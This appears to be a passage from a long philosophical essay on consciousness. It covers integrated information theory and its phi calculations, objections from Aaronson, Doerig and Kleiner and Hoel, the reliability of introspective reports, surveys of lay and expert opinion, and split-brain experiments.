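Albantakis and colleagues test a candidate axiom by asking whether anyone can conceive of an experience without it. They reject space, time and a sense of self as axioms, partly because people seem to lose them in dreams, in meditation or on drugs. They accept unity because, they argue, someone who tries to conceive of an experience that is not unitary ends up conceiving of two unitary experiences.

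### Finding the weakest cut

Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, described integrated information as what a whole specifies beyond what its parts specify. A simplified calculation can illustrate this with two units, A and B, each on or off, that update at the same moment.

Suppose each unit copies the other. If A is now on and B is off, then one step ago A was off and B was on. The pair could have been in any of four states, and its present state leaves only one, which gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information about its past. But A's present state alone gives no information about A's own past, because it depends only on B's previous state. The same is true of B.

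Whole minus parts: 2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

Now suppose that each unit copies itself. The pair still fixes its previous state, but each unit fixes its own half of it.

Whole minus parts: 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits

In the second case the two units do not form a whole, even if someone draws them on the same page. There are many ways to divide a larger system, so the procedure is to find the cut that makes the least difference and measure that difference. If two dense clusters of neurons communicate through a single thin bridge, that cut goes through the bridge.

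Albantakis and colleagues use a more elaborate measure, called system phi. They consider effects as well as causes and keep the smaller result. They also allow one-way cuts, because a unit that only sends signals to the others, or only receives them, is not truly part of the system. To cut a connection, they replace its signal with random noise. On the effect side, the formula is

φ = p × log₂(p / p_cut)

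Here *p* is the probability that the present state will produce the next state it most strongly selects, and *p_cut* is the probability of that next state after the cut. The *p* in front lowers the value for unreliable systems and is why the unit is the "ibit" instead of the bit.

If A and B copy each other perfectly, *p* is 1. Cutting both connections leaves each unit with an even chance of being in the right state, so *p_cut* is 1/4 and φ is 2 ibits. φ is the same on the cause side. If each unit copies the other correctly only nine times in ten, *p* is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and φ falls to 0.81 × log₂(0.81/0.25), or about 1.37 ibits. If each unit copies itself instead, the cut doesn't affect either unit's state, so *p_cut* equals *p* and φ is 0.

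The figure of 2 depends on a convention. Cutting only the connection from A to B gives *p_cut* = 1/2 and φ = 1, so this cut seems to make less difference. But to compare cuts of different sizes, the procedure divides each result by the largest φ that such a cut could produce, which is 1 for the one-way cut and 2 for the two-way cut. The two cuts then tie, and the tie-breaking rule selects the one with the larger undivided value. With the opposite rule, the pair would score 1 ibit. Albantakis and colleagues justify their rule by the principle that what exists is what exists the most, but nothing about the experience of a white wall seems to favour it, and they list some ties as unresolved.

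### Which whole, and how much experience

Many overlapping sets of units can score above zero, and the exclusion postulate selects the set with the highest score. In one simulated network, all six units together score 0.15 ibits but four of them score 0.27, so those four form the main "complex", or substrate of an experience. The other two form a separate complex with a low score. On this view, a whole brain and one of its hemispheres could not both be conscious at once, which rules out Roelofs's suggestion that two such subjects might share an experience.

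After finding a complex, Albantakis and colleagues measure its amount of consciousness with a second quantity, structure phi (Φ). This is the sum of the integrated information of every subset of units that has its own irreducible cause and effect, and of every overlap among these causes and effects. By these measures, a system can be unified without having much experience. Six units in a ring, each copying the one before with a little noise, have a fairly high system phi of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65, whereas six units in a lattice with varied cross-connections have a Φ of 11,452. Barrett and colleagues would replace Φ with several measures because they doubt that states of consciousness fall on a single scale.

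Nobody has calculated these quantities for a brain. Even six units could have up to 2⁶³ − 1 overlaps of the relevant kind, more than nine quintillion, though mathematicians can total them without listing each one. For a brain, researchers would also have to find the combination of units and update interval that maximises integration. The units could be neurons, groups of neurons or molecules, and the interval could be a millisecond or a second. Barrett and colleagues conclude that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems. In their view, researchers who study brain activity have so far computed only stand-ins for Φ, not approximations to it. A stand-in could be a good guide to who is conscious even if IIT were false.

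### Do the axioms support the theory?

Tim Bayne, who has defended the unity of human experience, argued in *On the axiomatic foundations of the integrated information theory of consciousness* (2018) that some of the theory's axioms are not self-evident and that the axioms are too weak to yield its postulates.

Exclusion is the axiom that is most clearly not self-evident. Barrett and colleagues, who are sympathetic to IIT, admit that it is not obvious from introspection and call it a reasonable assumption. The waking woman can tell that she sees the whole wall, but if part of her brain also supported a second experience of just the wall's left half, that experience could be hidden from her in the way Mendelovici described.

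The integration axiom is harder to deny, but it is a weaker claim than the unity thesis. If one patient had two separate streams of experience, the thesis would be false because it is about subjects, but the axiom would still hold because it is about experiences, and each stream would be unitary. Someone who tries to imagine a disunified experience and arrives at two unitary ones may have imagined a subject whose consciousness is divided. The axiom also doesn't tell us much about physics. A film can show one continuous scene although its frames do not act on one another, and it would take a further argument to show that a unified experience needs parts that act on one another.

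According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the conviction that experience is immediate, direct and unified leads IIT's proponents to rule out functionalism, the view that experience is a matter of how a system operates. Functionalists can reply that experience is unified, but that this unity is just access unity.

Albantakis and colleagues also argue that the postulates are sufficient for consciousness, because experience has no further essential properties. But even if every property of an experience had a physical counterpart in some system, it would not follow that the system had the experience. Similarly, a written score can specify the pitch, length and loudness of a note without making any sound.

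IIT's proponents answer objections of this kind by saying that they do not deduce the postulates from the axioms. They call the step an "inference to a good explanation", which people should judge by its scope, simplicity, consistency and testable predictions. They also accept that the axioms, or their translation into postulates, may turn out to be unsound. This is a reasonable reply, but it means that the axioms only motivate the theory and that support for it has to come from elsewhere.

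### Simple systems with high scores

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a good theory should at least get clear cases right, implying that people are conscious and that a DVD player is not. He then described a system that takes a list of *n* whole numbers, treats them as the coefficients of a polynomial and outputs the polynomial's values at *n* points. Given two numbers *a* and *b*, for example, it outputs *a* + *b* and *a* + 2*b*. The sums wrap round at some large prime number *q*, as hours do on a clock. Every output depends on every input, so any way of cutting the system in two loses a great deal of information. DVD players use calculations like this to correct errors.

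Using an older definition of phi, Aaronson found that one version of the system scores (*n*/2) log₂ *q*, which is half the information it can hold. He estimated that a version with about 10¹⁴ numbers would outscore any human brain. In his original system, every cut also tied, so phi had no definite value. He got a definite and very high value only by duplicating some of the outputs, which made the system *less* integrated.

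Tononi accepts the conclusion and goes further, saying in replies quoted in Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* that even a flat square grid of XOR gates (which output 1 when their two inputs differ) is conscious. He compares Aaronson's appeal to common sense with the old certainty that the Sun goes round the Earth, and says that facts about the brain are a better test. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons and the cerebral cortex about 16 billion, yet removing the cerebellum hardly affects consciousness. IIT can explain this because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with one another.

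Tononi also argues that seeing a blank wall is a richer experience than it seems, because the viewer is aware of countless places and of which are left, right, near or far. He thinks the causal relations in a grid of units have the same structure as this experience. He and Andrew Haun later developed this idea in more detail. Dividing a connected patch of such a grid always cuts a connection, and the patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions of a visual scene. Barrett and colleagues consider this a notable achievement and say that no other major theory has explained why visual space feels as it does.

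Aaronson answers that clear cases determine what a word means. If a new thermometer showed boiling water as colder than ice, physicists would conclude that it measured something other than temperature. He also accuses Tononi of a double standard. If common sense cannot show that a grid is unconscious, it cannot show that the cerebellum is unconscious either, because the cerebellum might have a rich experience that nobody reports. IIT's implication that the cerebellum is unconscious would then not count in the theory's favor.

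Tononi has evidence here beyond common sense. People who lose their cerebellum can still describe what they experience, which suggests that the cerebellum contributes little to *their* experience. As Aaronson says, this leaves open whether the cerebellum has a separate experience of its own. If people's reports cannot settle that, they cannot settle whether a grid has experience either.

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, partly defend IIT by denying that a strange prediction can refute a theory by itself, because refuting it would require an independent way to find out whether the grid is conscious. Aaronson also listed the lack of an independent consciousness meter as an obvious dilemma for anyone testing such a theory, in a 2019 talk, *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*. The philosopher Adam Pautz, in *What is IIT?* (2018), says IIT is attractive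 because it is a simple and elegant theory linking consciousness to the physical world. Making an exception for grids would spoil that simplicity. Without a meter, how much the grids reduce IIT's credibility depends on how sure one already is that grids feel nothing.

### The unfolding argument

Adrien Doerig and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, raised a more general objection. Signals in a recurrent network can return to where they started, while in a feedforward network they travel only one way. Feedforward networks always have a system phi of zero, because there is always a place to cut where nothing flows back. But a recurrent network can be "unfolded" into a feedforward one that gives the same outputs. Suppose A and B copy each other for three steps. An engineer could build four pairs of units in a row, with each pair passing its states, swapped, to the next. The last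 pair would end up in the same state as A and B, though no signal had travelled backwards. Each extra step requires another pair, but a feedforward copy can be built for any task of limited length.

1. Scientists can test claims about experience only through what people and other systems say or do.
2. For any recurrent network, there could be a feedforward network that says and does the same.
3. According to IIT, the first may be conscious and the second cannot be.
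4. So no experiment could support this difference, and IIT is either false or outside science.

IIT's defenders accept the second and third steps. Albantakis and colleagues give their own example of three circuits with three units each, each of which counts coins at a tollbooth and opens the gate after the eighth. The circuits go through equivalent sequences of states, but the first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64, while the third breaks up into three tiny complexes instead of forming a single system. The researchers conclude that consciousness is about "being, not doing".

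Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, point out that researchers cannot agree on whether an observation falsifies a theory unless they first agree on how to infer experience from that observation. If they infer experience from inputs and outputs alone, the unfolding argument refutes every theory on which internal wiring matters. If they don't, they can share the same data and still disagree about whether the data falsify a theory.

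Ellia, in a doctoral thesis defending IIT, argues that anyone who accepts this first step must also accept a radical functionalism that cannot account for clinical practice. Two patients with brain injuries may both lie still and not respond, yet a doctor who examines their brains assumes that one could be conscious and the other not. In *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) add that behaviour is an essential tool for studying consciousness, but that it is a mistake to assume science should account only for objective properties.

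The clinical example is good evidence that researchers can go beyond behaviour, but not that they can do without it. Doctors trust a measure of brain activity because researchers first checked it on people who could say whether they had been conscious. A defender of IIT might appeal instead to her own case, since she knows that she has experiences and that her brain is recurrent. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig replied to this kind of defence in *First-Person Experience Cannot Rescue Causal Structure Theories from the Unfolding Argument* (2021). An unfolded copy of the defender would make the same appeal in the same words. Even if she is right about herself, she knows only that one recurrent system is conscious, not whether any feedforward system is.

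*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats the dispute as one about what a copy of a conscious brain must preserve to be conscious. Many functionalists think the same algorithm is enough. IIT also requires the same intrinsic causal structure, which a silicon chip could have in principle but an unfolded network does not. Lamme's theory of recurrent processing can be read either way, depending on whether the recurrence that matters is in the algorithm or in the physical connections. The unfolding argument applies only to the second reading.

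### When predictions and reports come apart

Kleiner and Hoel think the problem goes beyond IIT, and blame the way researchers test theories of consciousness. In a typical experiment, a theory takes internal data, such as a brain scan, and predicts an experience. The experimenter takes a report, such as a sentence or a button press, and infers an experience. If *o* stands for all the data from one trial, the theory fails when

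inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*),

that is, when the inferred experience is not among those the theory allows.

Suppose a woman says "I see a cat", and a theory correctly predicts from her brain activity that she sees one. Now replace her with a system that says the same words but whose internal data lead the theory to an incompatible prediction. Kleiner and Hoel call this a substitution. The experimenter infers the same experience both times because the reports are the same. If that inference is right, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong.

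Unfolding a network is one of many kinds of substitution. A different neural network or a suitably programmed computer could produce the same reports with very different internal workings. Kleiner and Hoel assume only that internal data and reports can vary independently and that the theory does not make the same prediction about everything. They prove that there is then a substitution for every possible report, so either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

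A theorist could try to avoid this problem by tying predictions to reports, for example by defining consciousness as whatever a system can report. But by Kleiner and Hoel's second theorem, if the data behind the prediction always follow from the report, the theory is either already false or impossible to falsify, because we know before running the experiment that prediction and report will agree. They think this arguably applies to global workspace theory. Its defenders can reply that broadcasting is a brain event that researchers can measure without relying on reports. But then broadcasts and reports can vary independently, and the first theorem applies instead.

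Kleiner and Hoel argue that other sciences avoid the dilemma because they have two independent sources of evidence. Physicists, for example, can measure temperature with a thermometer and the motion of molecules by another method. In consciousness research, a system's physical state is supposed to determine both the scan and the report, as it would in a zombie, so neither gives separate access to the experience.

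The first theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the same words justify the same inference whatever produces them, yet nobody thinks that a recording of "I see a cat" sees a cat. Kleiner and Hoel consider trusting only human reports, but object that an octopus acting as though it were in pain would then not count as evidence against a theory that denied its pain. This is a good reason to give octopus behavior some weight, but researchers could do that and still give none to the recording. They need a way to decide which internal differences matter that does not come from the theory they are testing. A defender of IIT who ignores feedforward machines' reports because the machines are feedforward is assuming that IIT is true.

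Trusting only humans might not be enough, since Kleiner and Hoel suspect that substitutions are possible within a single human brain. IIT suggests how. Albantakis and colleagues distinguish a unit that is off from one that cannot switch on. One of their five-unit networks has a Φ of 22.26 when a certain unit is on and slightly less when it is off. Disabling that unit while it is off changes no unit's state, but Φ drops to 3.35. Suppose a surgeon briefly disabled some neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. The rest of the patient's brain, including the parts that control speech, would carry on exactly as before. She would say the same things during that time, even though her experience could change according to IIT. Over a longer period, in which some of those neurons would have fired, her reports might differ, but many rival theories would also predict that.

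Kleiner and Hoel see two ways forward. One is to look for a "lenient" dependence, in which reports constrain predictions without fixing them, though they know of no theory or test that achieves this. The other is to suppose that experience affects physical events in ways that physics alone would not predict, so that researchers could look for those effects. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) defends functionalist theories against their argument. In a sequel, *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), Hoel complains that many readers have overlooked the second theorem, which implies that anyone who insists that predictions must change whenever inferences do, and in the same way, has adopted a theory about inputs and outputs that no experiment can test.

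Hoel also argues that the dilemma disproves consciousness in large language models but not in humans, because humans learn continually. A language model's connections normally stay fixed after training, whereas a person's brain keeps changing. It is unclear whether this difference exempts humans from the dilemma, because there is still some rule that maps everything that has happened to a person so far to her next response, and a large enough fixed system could in principle follow that rule.

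Barrett and colleagues separate "strong" IIT from a more modest "weak" IIT. Strong IIT identifies experience with integrated cause-effect structure everywhere in nature. Weak IIT is only the claim that measures of integration help to explain differences in consciousness in particular experiments, such as those comparing waking people with people under anaesthesia. Weak IIT does not cover grids or unfolded networks, so nobody can refute it by building one. But a researcher who accepts only weak IIT must argue that a newborn's brain is enough like an adult's before applying the theory to newborns.

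## What people report when asked about their own consciousness

Scientists who test theories of consciousness depend on adults' reports of what they experience. These reports are probably reliable on simple questions, such as whether a bright light has just flashed. People have more difficulty reporting whether all their experiences are unified. That question is about the structure of a whole experience rather than any one thing in it, and introspectors have often disagreed about structure.

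### Disagreements among introspectors

Some people report that all their thinking consists of sensations and images, including inner speech. Others report abstract thoughts with no images. For example, when someone remembers that she should telephone her sister, she may hear the words in her head or picture her sister's face. The two groups disagree about whether she could experience the thought without either.

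Schwitzgebel, who traced many such disputes in his 2011 book *Perplexities of Consciousness*, also describes a disagreement about how much people experience at once. Some introspectors would say that the reader constantly feels her feet in her shoes, hears distant traffic and feels slightly hungry, even while absorbed in her book. Others would say that she experiences only the one or few things she is attending to. The answer affects how much the unity thesis claims. If she experiences only the print until she turns her attention to the blackbird, she has hardly any simultaneous experiences to unify.

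People disagree about how much of what they see looks doubled. Anyone who holds a finger close to their nose and looks past it will see two fingers. Some researchers in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries reported that nearly everything looks doubled, and argued that people overlook it because they attend to the point where the two eyes' lines of sight meet. Schwitzgebel finds this extremely hard to accept from his own experience, but most of the graduate students in his seminar came to agree with it after reading the literature. Their reports don't show whether they noticed doubling that had always been there, or whether the reading changed their experience or only what they were willing to say about it.

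Some of these disagreements may reflect real differences between people. If one person thinks mostly in pictures and another hardly ever does, both can be right about themselves and mistaken only in assuming that everyone else is the same. This explanation is less convincing for disagreements about double vision, since most people's eyes work together in much the same way.

### Does introspection find unity or create it?

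Schwitzgebel gives three reasons why introspection cannot show that a feature is essential to consciousness. Introspectors are unreliable, they can examine only some of their own experiences, and all of them are human.

Unreliability may be the least serious of these problems for reports of unity, because people who disagree about images or double vision could still agree that their experiences occur together. But their agreement is good evidence only if they reach it independently. Someone who has read that experience forms a single field may look for one and judge that she has found it, much as the students did with double images.

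Reports draw on a limited sample of experiences, because people cannot introspect or remember an experience to which they have no access. Schwitzgebel compares inferring that all experience is knowable from the experiences people can access to meeting the regulars at a masonic lodge and inferring that everyone is a freemason. The sample may also be biased towards unity. If people have disunified experiences but forget them at once, everything they remember will seem unified.

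Introspection might create the unity it appears to find. Suppose a friend asks the reader whether the blackbird's song and the ache in her knee belong to one experience. To answer, she attends to both, and this may combine them for the first time, just as opening a fridge to check whether its light is always on turns the light on. Answering from memory has the same problem, because she has to bring the two remembered experiences together to compare them.

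When someone reports experiencing a song and an ache together, she is using the contents of both states jointly, so they have access unity at that moment. Her report cannot show whether they would have had phenomenal unity if nobody had asked. This doesn't make disunity likely, because she would give the same report if her experience had been unified all along, and that is the simpler explanation. But Bayne's positive case for the unity thesis rests largely on such judgements, so he has to appeal to simplicity as well as introspection.

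One clear case of disunified experience would show that unity is not essential to consciousness, but it would be hard to recognise. Someone who reported having two experiences at once, but not together, would have had to survey both, and Schwitzgebel warns that people find this kind of structure surprisingly difficult to introspect.

Introspective reports come only from humans, so they cannot establish that experience must be unified in every possible subject. Even if human experience is always unified, a lizard's or a garden snail's might not be. This limitation does not affect Bayne's narrower claim that human consciousness has never divided.

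### Experience without a self

Some reports suggest that consciousness can lack features that other people consider essential. Gamma and Metzinger (2021), in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)*, surveyed meditators about "pure awareness", in which a person is aware of awareness itself and, on many accounts, of nothing else. Each respondent chose one such experience and answered 92 questions about it, mostly on a sliding scale from 0 to 100. Of the 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. About three-quarters of these came from people who meditated regularly.

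Gamma and Metzinger then sorted the questions into twelve groups whose answers tended to rise and fall together. In one group, people who gave high ratings for emptiness, or for a kind of knowing that had no object and knew only itself, tended to give low ratings for a sense of self. Gamma and Metzinger take this as evidence that people can be aware of awareness without experiencing themselves as the one who is aware. Another work, *Nondual Awareness and Minimal Phenomenal Experience*, lists reports of a reduced or absent self during sensory deprivation, under drugs and on the edge of sleep.

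These reports bear less directly on unity than they seem to. One question was about "an experience of oneness or unity", but feeling at one with the world is different from having experiences that are all parts of a single total experience. A person can feel fragmented while that feeling, her headache and the sound of rain all belong to one total experience. If pure awareness has no other content, it satisfies the unity thesis trivially, because there is nothing in it to unify.

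The survey also shows how uncertain such reports are. Gamma and Metzinger included two almost identical questions about whether the experience had a non-visual quality of radiance. Only about half the respondents answered the second question within ten points of their answer to the first. The wording differed slightly, and respondents' idea of the experience may have shifted as they worked through the questionnaire. Gamma and Metzinger also worry about "theory contamination". Many meditators belong to traditions with firm views about what awareness is like, and may have reported what their teachers or books had led them to expect.

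Researchers also have to explain how anyone could remember an experience that had no self in it. If autobiographical memory is memory of what one experienced as a self, it cannot include such a state. Gamma and Metzinger suggest that the brain might store the state and add the self when recalling it, though nobody has yet gathered evidence on this. In a more ordinary case, a woman absorbed in a film may not think of herself for an hour and still remember the plot. But when she says that she had no sense of self during that hour, she may be inferring this from having no memory of one.

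### Reports as evidence of how things seem

Daniel Dennett proposed a way to use such reports without first deciding whether they are true. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he called it heterophenomenology, meaning the study of another person's experience from the outside. It works roughly as follows:

1. The researcher records what a person says about her experience.
2. The researcher interprets her words as expressing beliefs about that experience.
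3. These beliefs make up a description of how things seem to her, and on this she has the last word.
4. The researcher looks for whatever causes her to have these beliefs, which may or may not resemble what she described.

Dennett compares interpreting people's reports of their own consciousness to reading a novel. Readers can agree about what happens in the story without believing that any of it took place. Similarly, an anthropologist can learn from believers what their forest god looks like and how he behaves without deciding whether he exists.

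When a meditator reports a selfless state, researchers need to explain why it seemed to her that there was no self. Likewise, when they study the unity thesis, they need to explain why people believe their experiences form a whole. Illusionists and their opponents can both accept that people have these impressions and beliefs, which makes them a good starting point for research. The claim that people believe their experience is unified is much weaker than the claim that it really is unified.

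Dennett's method is neutral about whether people's beliefs about their experience are true, but it can miss experiences they have no beliefs about. If Block's man in conversation experienced the noise of the drill all morning without forming any belief about it, a record of his beliefs would contain nothing about the drill until he noticed it at noon. Someone who thinks such experiences are common will consider the record incomplete, while Dennett would ask what reason anyone has to believe in them.

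### What people mean by the word

Comparing people's reports is useful only if they are all describing the same thing. Critch's interviewees, who gave such different accounts of consciousness, were mostly academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics. He spoke to them informally between 2008 and 2018, asking whether they were conscious and, if they said yes, how they could tell. He then pressed them to describe the structure of what they had found in enough detail that a program could in principle check for it in another mind. Most of the conversations lasted one to three hours. Critch took few notes and later reported about thirty of them from memory.

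Critch remembered seventeen different answers from the people he asked about their consciousness, each given by no more than about three people. The answers included introspection, a sense of purpose, pleasure and pain, being awake, and sensing where one's limbs are. One person named the sense of balance. When Critch told people what others had said, more than 80% seemed surprised. He concluded that people use the word "consciousness" for whichever inner process they value, and that the hard problem is a dispute about language.

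About two people named the coherence of experience as a whole, in which every part is related or connectable to every other. Of the answers, this comes closest to defining consciousness as unified experience, but it requires more than phenomenal unity. One person who read Critch's account could see no real connection between the couch they were sitting on, an otter-shaped pillow on the floor and their idea of going out to buy food, but all three can still occur together in one experience.

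Critics objected that, by ruling out "awareness" and "experience", Critch had collected theories of consciousness instead of meanings. Before atoms were discovered, people would have disagreed about what matter is made of while still talking about the same thing. Another critic pointed out that when people had several ideas, Critch kept talking to them until they settled on a main one. A driver asked to name the most important thing about a car might say that it gets her from one place to another, but she would not define "car" that way, since a train does the same.

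Critch replied that consciousness, whatever people mean by it, is almost certainly a physical process, and that everyone could have turned out to be describing the same one. Instead, they gave coherent descriptions of different processes that probably all occur in the brain. He accepted that his conclusion depends on assuming that they were referring to physical processes. But people can refer to a process without being able to describe it, just as two passengers who hear the same rattle in an engine may blame different parts and both be wrong. Critch's interviews leave open whether people were referring to different processes or giving different descriptions of the same one.

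People agree more when they can use ordinary words. In a 2022 survey, Graziano and Christian asked 202 members of the public to say in their own words what consciousness is. They classed 89% of the answers as "receptive", meaning that the answers described consciousness as knowing, perceiving, being aware or experiencing. Only 33% mentioned making decisions or controlling behaviour, 19% mentioned being awake or alert, and three people mentioned a specific scholarly theory. This is some evidence against Critch's conclusion. However, the "receptive" category is broad enough to include both knowing that a bird is singing, which could be a matter of access, and hearing its song in a particular way, which is a matter of experience, so the result does not show that most people separate the two.

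The way researchers score answers can also hide what people mean. *Do Octopuses Have a Brain?*, a survey of school students, asked what it means to have consciousness and accepted only one of six choices, "to know you exist". Nearly half the students chose it, from 31% in elementary school to 78% in high school. Students who chose "to feel pain" got the question wrong, although many philosophers would consider that the better answer. Another question asked who or what has consciousness, and the researchers accepted only the student and a Neanderthal, so the 35% who included a snail were also wrong. Older students chose the researchers' definition more often, which is not evidence that they understood consciousness better.

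Translation can also make answers hard to compare. French *conscience* and Italian *coscienza* can mean either consciousness or moral conscience, so a respondent may be thinking about guilt. A difference between countries could come from the survey's wording rather than from how people think about experience.

### Do non-philosophers have the concept of experience?

Philosophers usually treat seeing red and feeling pain as two examples of the same thing, because there is something it is like to have either experience. In 2010, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery tested whether other people do the same. They described a simple robot that either picked out a red box when told to or received an electric shock from a box and pushed it away. Philosophers tended to say that the robot neither saw red nor felt pain, while other people tended to say that it saw red but did not feel pain. Sytsma and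 Machery concluded that most people do not have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness.

Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, describes a similar view as the leading interpretation of experiments in this area. On this view, people without academic knowledge of consciousness do not notice its phenomenal aspect. If they don't, that undermines Schwitzgebel's definition by example, which relies on ordinary people finding one obvious feature that sights and pains share.

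But the robot experiment may reveal more about how people use the verb "see" than about their concepts. People say that an automatic door "sees" a customer when they mean only that it detects her, and they rarely use "feel pain" so loosely. Someone could say that the robot saw red in this loose sense and still believe that red looks a certain way to her and no way to the robot. To find out whether people mean this, a researcher has to explain which sense of "see" she is asking about, which may teach them the concept she wanted to test for.

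A similar question is whether the hard problem seems obvious to most people. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) describes a survey in which laypeople rated consciousness and digestion on the same questions, such as whether each consists of something physical and whether a physical basis is enough to produce it. Participants generally treated digestion as physical but were divided about consciousness. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were more likely to say that consciousness is not physical.

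The comparison with digestion shows that people were not simply reluctant to call any bodily process physical. The link with belief in a soul could run either way, since religious teaching may make consciousness seem non-physical, or people who already see it that way may find a soul easier to believe in. In either case, a solution to the meta-problem has to explain why many people feel that consciousness could not be physical and many others do not. An explanation based on something every human brain does would probably need an addition to cover the second group.

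### What researchers believe

In *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state*, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues report the views of 166 consciousness researchers who attended the field's main conference in 2018 or 2019. Respondents rated their agreement on a five-point scale.

| Question | "Definitely" or "probably" yes |
|---|---|
| Does experience include more than we have cognitive access to? | 60.6% |
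| Does consciousness require higher-order states? | 34.5% |
| Would a full account of functions and behaviour leave something out? | 67.5% |
| Could there be a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness? | 67.3% |
| Are zombies possible under the actual laws of physics? | 33.9% |
| Does Mary learn something new when she first sees colour? | 89.6% |

Francken and colleagues counted 75% on one side as a consensus, and only one of their eleven general questions reached it. That question was about Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. She has learned all the physical facts about colour vision in a black-and-white room, and then she leaves it. The result needs some interpretation, because the questionnaire described Mary as knowing "everything about colour vision", which, taken literally, leaves her nothing to learn about it. Most respondents presumably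 knew the story and answered the question they thought the researchers had meant to ask.

About two-thirds thought that explaining all the functions would leave something out, and about two-thirds thought that a complete biophysical explanation was possible, so at least a third must have thought both. Someone could consistently hold both views by thinking that experience depends on living cells, and not just on what the cells do for the organism. The zombie question is also ambiguous. A dualist like Chalmers could answer yes because zombies break no law of physics, or no because he believes that further laws connect physical processes with experience.

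Researchers also tended to define consciousness in ways that matched the theories they favoured. Those who favoured higher-order theories were more likely to say that consciousness requires higher-order states, and less likely to believe in experience beyond access. Those who favoured integrated information theory (IIT) were more likely to believe in such experience. The survey cannot show whether people chose a theory to fit their definition or changed their definition to fit the theory. Either way, an experiment that relies on one side's definition may not persuade the other.

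They agreed more about how to detect consciousness. When researchers ranked the best measures of whether someone consciously perceives a stimulus, they chose the person's own report of seeing it far more often than any other measure. Reports made the top three for 97 researchers, compared with 24 for measures of brain activity. Relying on reports is probably sensible when the stimulus is a brief flash, but it doesn't help answer the question that most divided these researchers, which was whether people experience more than they can report.

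*Unpacking the Complexities of Consciousness* (Mudrik, 2025) describes a debate at the same conference in 2022, in which proponents of five theories said what their theories were meant to explain and what might refute them. They disagreed more than they agreed, even about what consciousness is and how to identify a conscious state. All five theories rely mainly on the cerebral cortex and some others do not, so the range of views in the field is wider still.

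If researchers all meant the same thing by "consciousness", they could stop talking past one another, but they would still have to find out what it is and which creatures have it. For centuries, doctors could agree about which patients had a fever while holding quite different theories of what a fever was. Their agreement meant that they were arguing about the same condition, and that a new theory had to account for the same patients. It did not show which theory was right, or whether a lizard could have a fever.

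For *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) questioned 247 people at two conferences in 2025, telling them that "consciousness" would always mean phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. With the definition fixed, 75% said that newborns are typically conscious, 9% said they are not, and the rest were agnostic or gave another answer. Respondents were much more divided about flies, which 48% thought could be conscious, and worms, with 41%. No theory had majority support. The most popular was the global neuronal workspace theory, which 39% found promising. Respondents favoured behaviour and brain activity over theories as guides to whether an infant is conscious.

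These figures describe people who chose to answer, many of whom had never written about infants. They also do not make it 75% likely that the newborn with the pricked heel feels pain. If most respondents shared an assumption, such as that a cry like ours expresses a feeling like ours, their agreement is little evidence for it.

Some respondents may not have used the survey's definition of "conscious", under which any creature with experience is conscious. Only 186 people said that newborns are typically conscious, but 215 said that newborns have sensory experience, so at least 29 said the second without saying the first. Some of them may have been unsure whether newborns have experience, and meant only that any experience they had would be sensory. Others may have read the definition but still used "conscious" to mean something more demanding, such as being self-aware.

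## Split-brain patients

People normally give one answer when asked about their experience. After a rare brain operation, a patient may say one thing about what she has just seen but pick out something different with her left hand. These patients are the best-known candidates for people with divided experience.

Split-brain surgery cuts the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What Split-Brain Patients Reveal About Consciousness*, surgeons first performed it in the early 1940s to stop epileptic seizures from spreading from one hemisphere to the other. Some surgeons also cut smaller connections between the hemispheres, while others leave part of the corpus callosum in place, so patients differ in which connections remain.

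Early split-brain patients seemed so little affected by the surgery that the neuroscientist Roger Sperry wondered what the corpus callosum was for. *A little history goes a long way* recounts that he studied cats and monkeys to find out. In the 1960s, he and his student Michael Gazzaniga tested human patients and found effects that nobody had noticed in ordinary life.

### The key and the ring

The experiments rely on nerves crossing over between the brain and the body. Each hemisphere receives signals from the opposite side of the visual field, whichever eye they come through. Each also receives touch signals from the opposite hand and largely controls its movement. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak.

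Lövgren (2025), in *Phenomenal Disunities in the Split Brain*, describes a trial that Sperry reported in 1974:

1. The patient looks at a fixed point between two screens, which hide her hands.
2. The word "key" appears on the left and "ring" on the right for a tenth of a second. She has no time to move her eyes, so "key" reaches only her right hemisphere and "ring" only her left.
3. The experimenter asks what she saw. She says "ring" and denies seeing another word.
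4. He asks her to find the matching object with her left hand. She picks out a key, although a ring and a keyring are also within reach.
5. He asks what she has picked up, and she says it is a ring.

The usual explanation is that her left hemisphere, which controls speech, received only "ring", while her right hemisphere, which guides her left hand, received only "key". She gives the wrong answer at the end because her left hemisphere still has no information about the key.

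Touch gives similar results. In an interview in *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), the psychologist Michael Miller describes putting a comb in the left hand of a patient whose eyes are closed. She cannot say what it is, but if he tells her to use it, she combs her hair.

One patient, known as Joe, seemed to play a guessing game with himself. Experimenters flashed a digit on his left, and he guessed it aloud. After each guess he pointed up or down with his left hand to show whether to go higher or lower, until he said the right number. This looks like one mind helping another, but de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, suggest that Joe may have known the answer all along and had trouble putting it into words, in which case the game just helped him say it.

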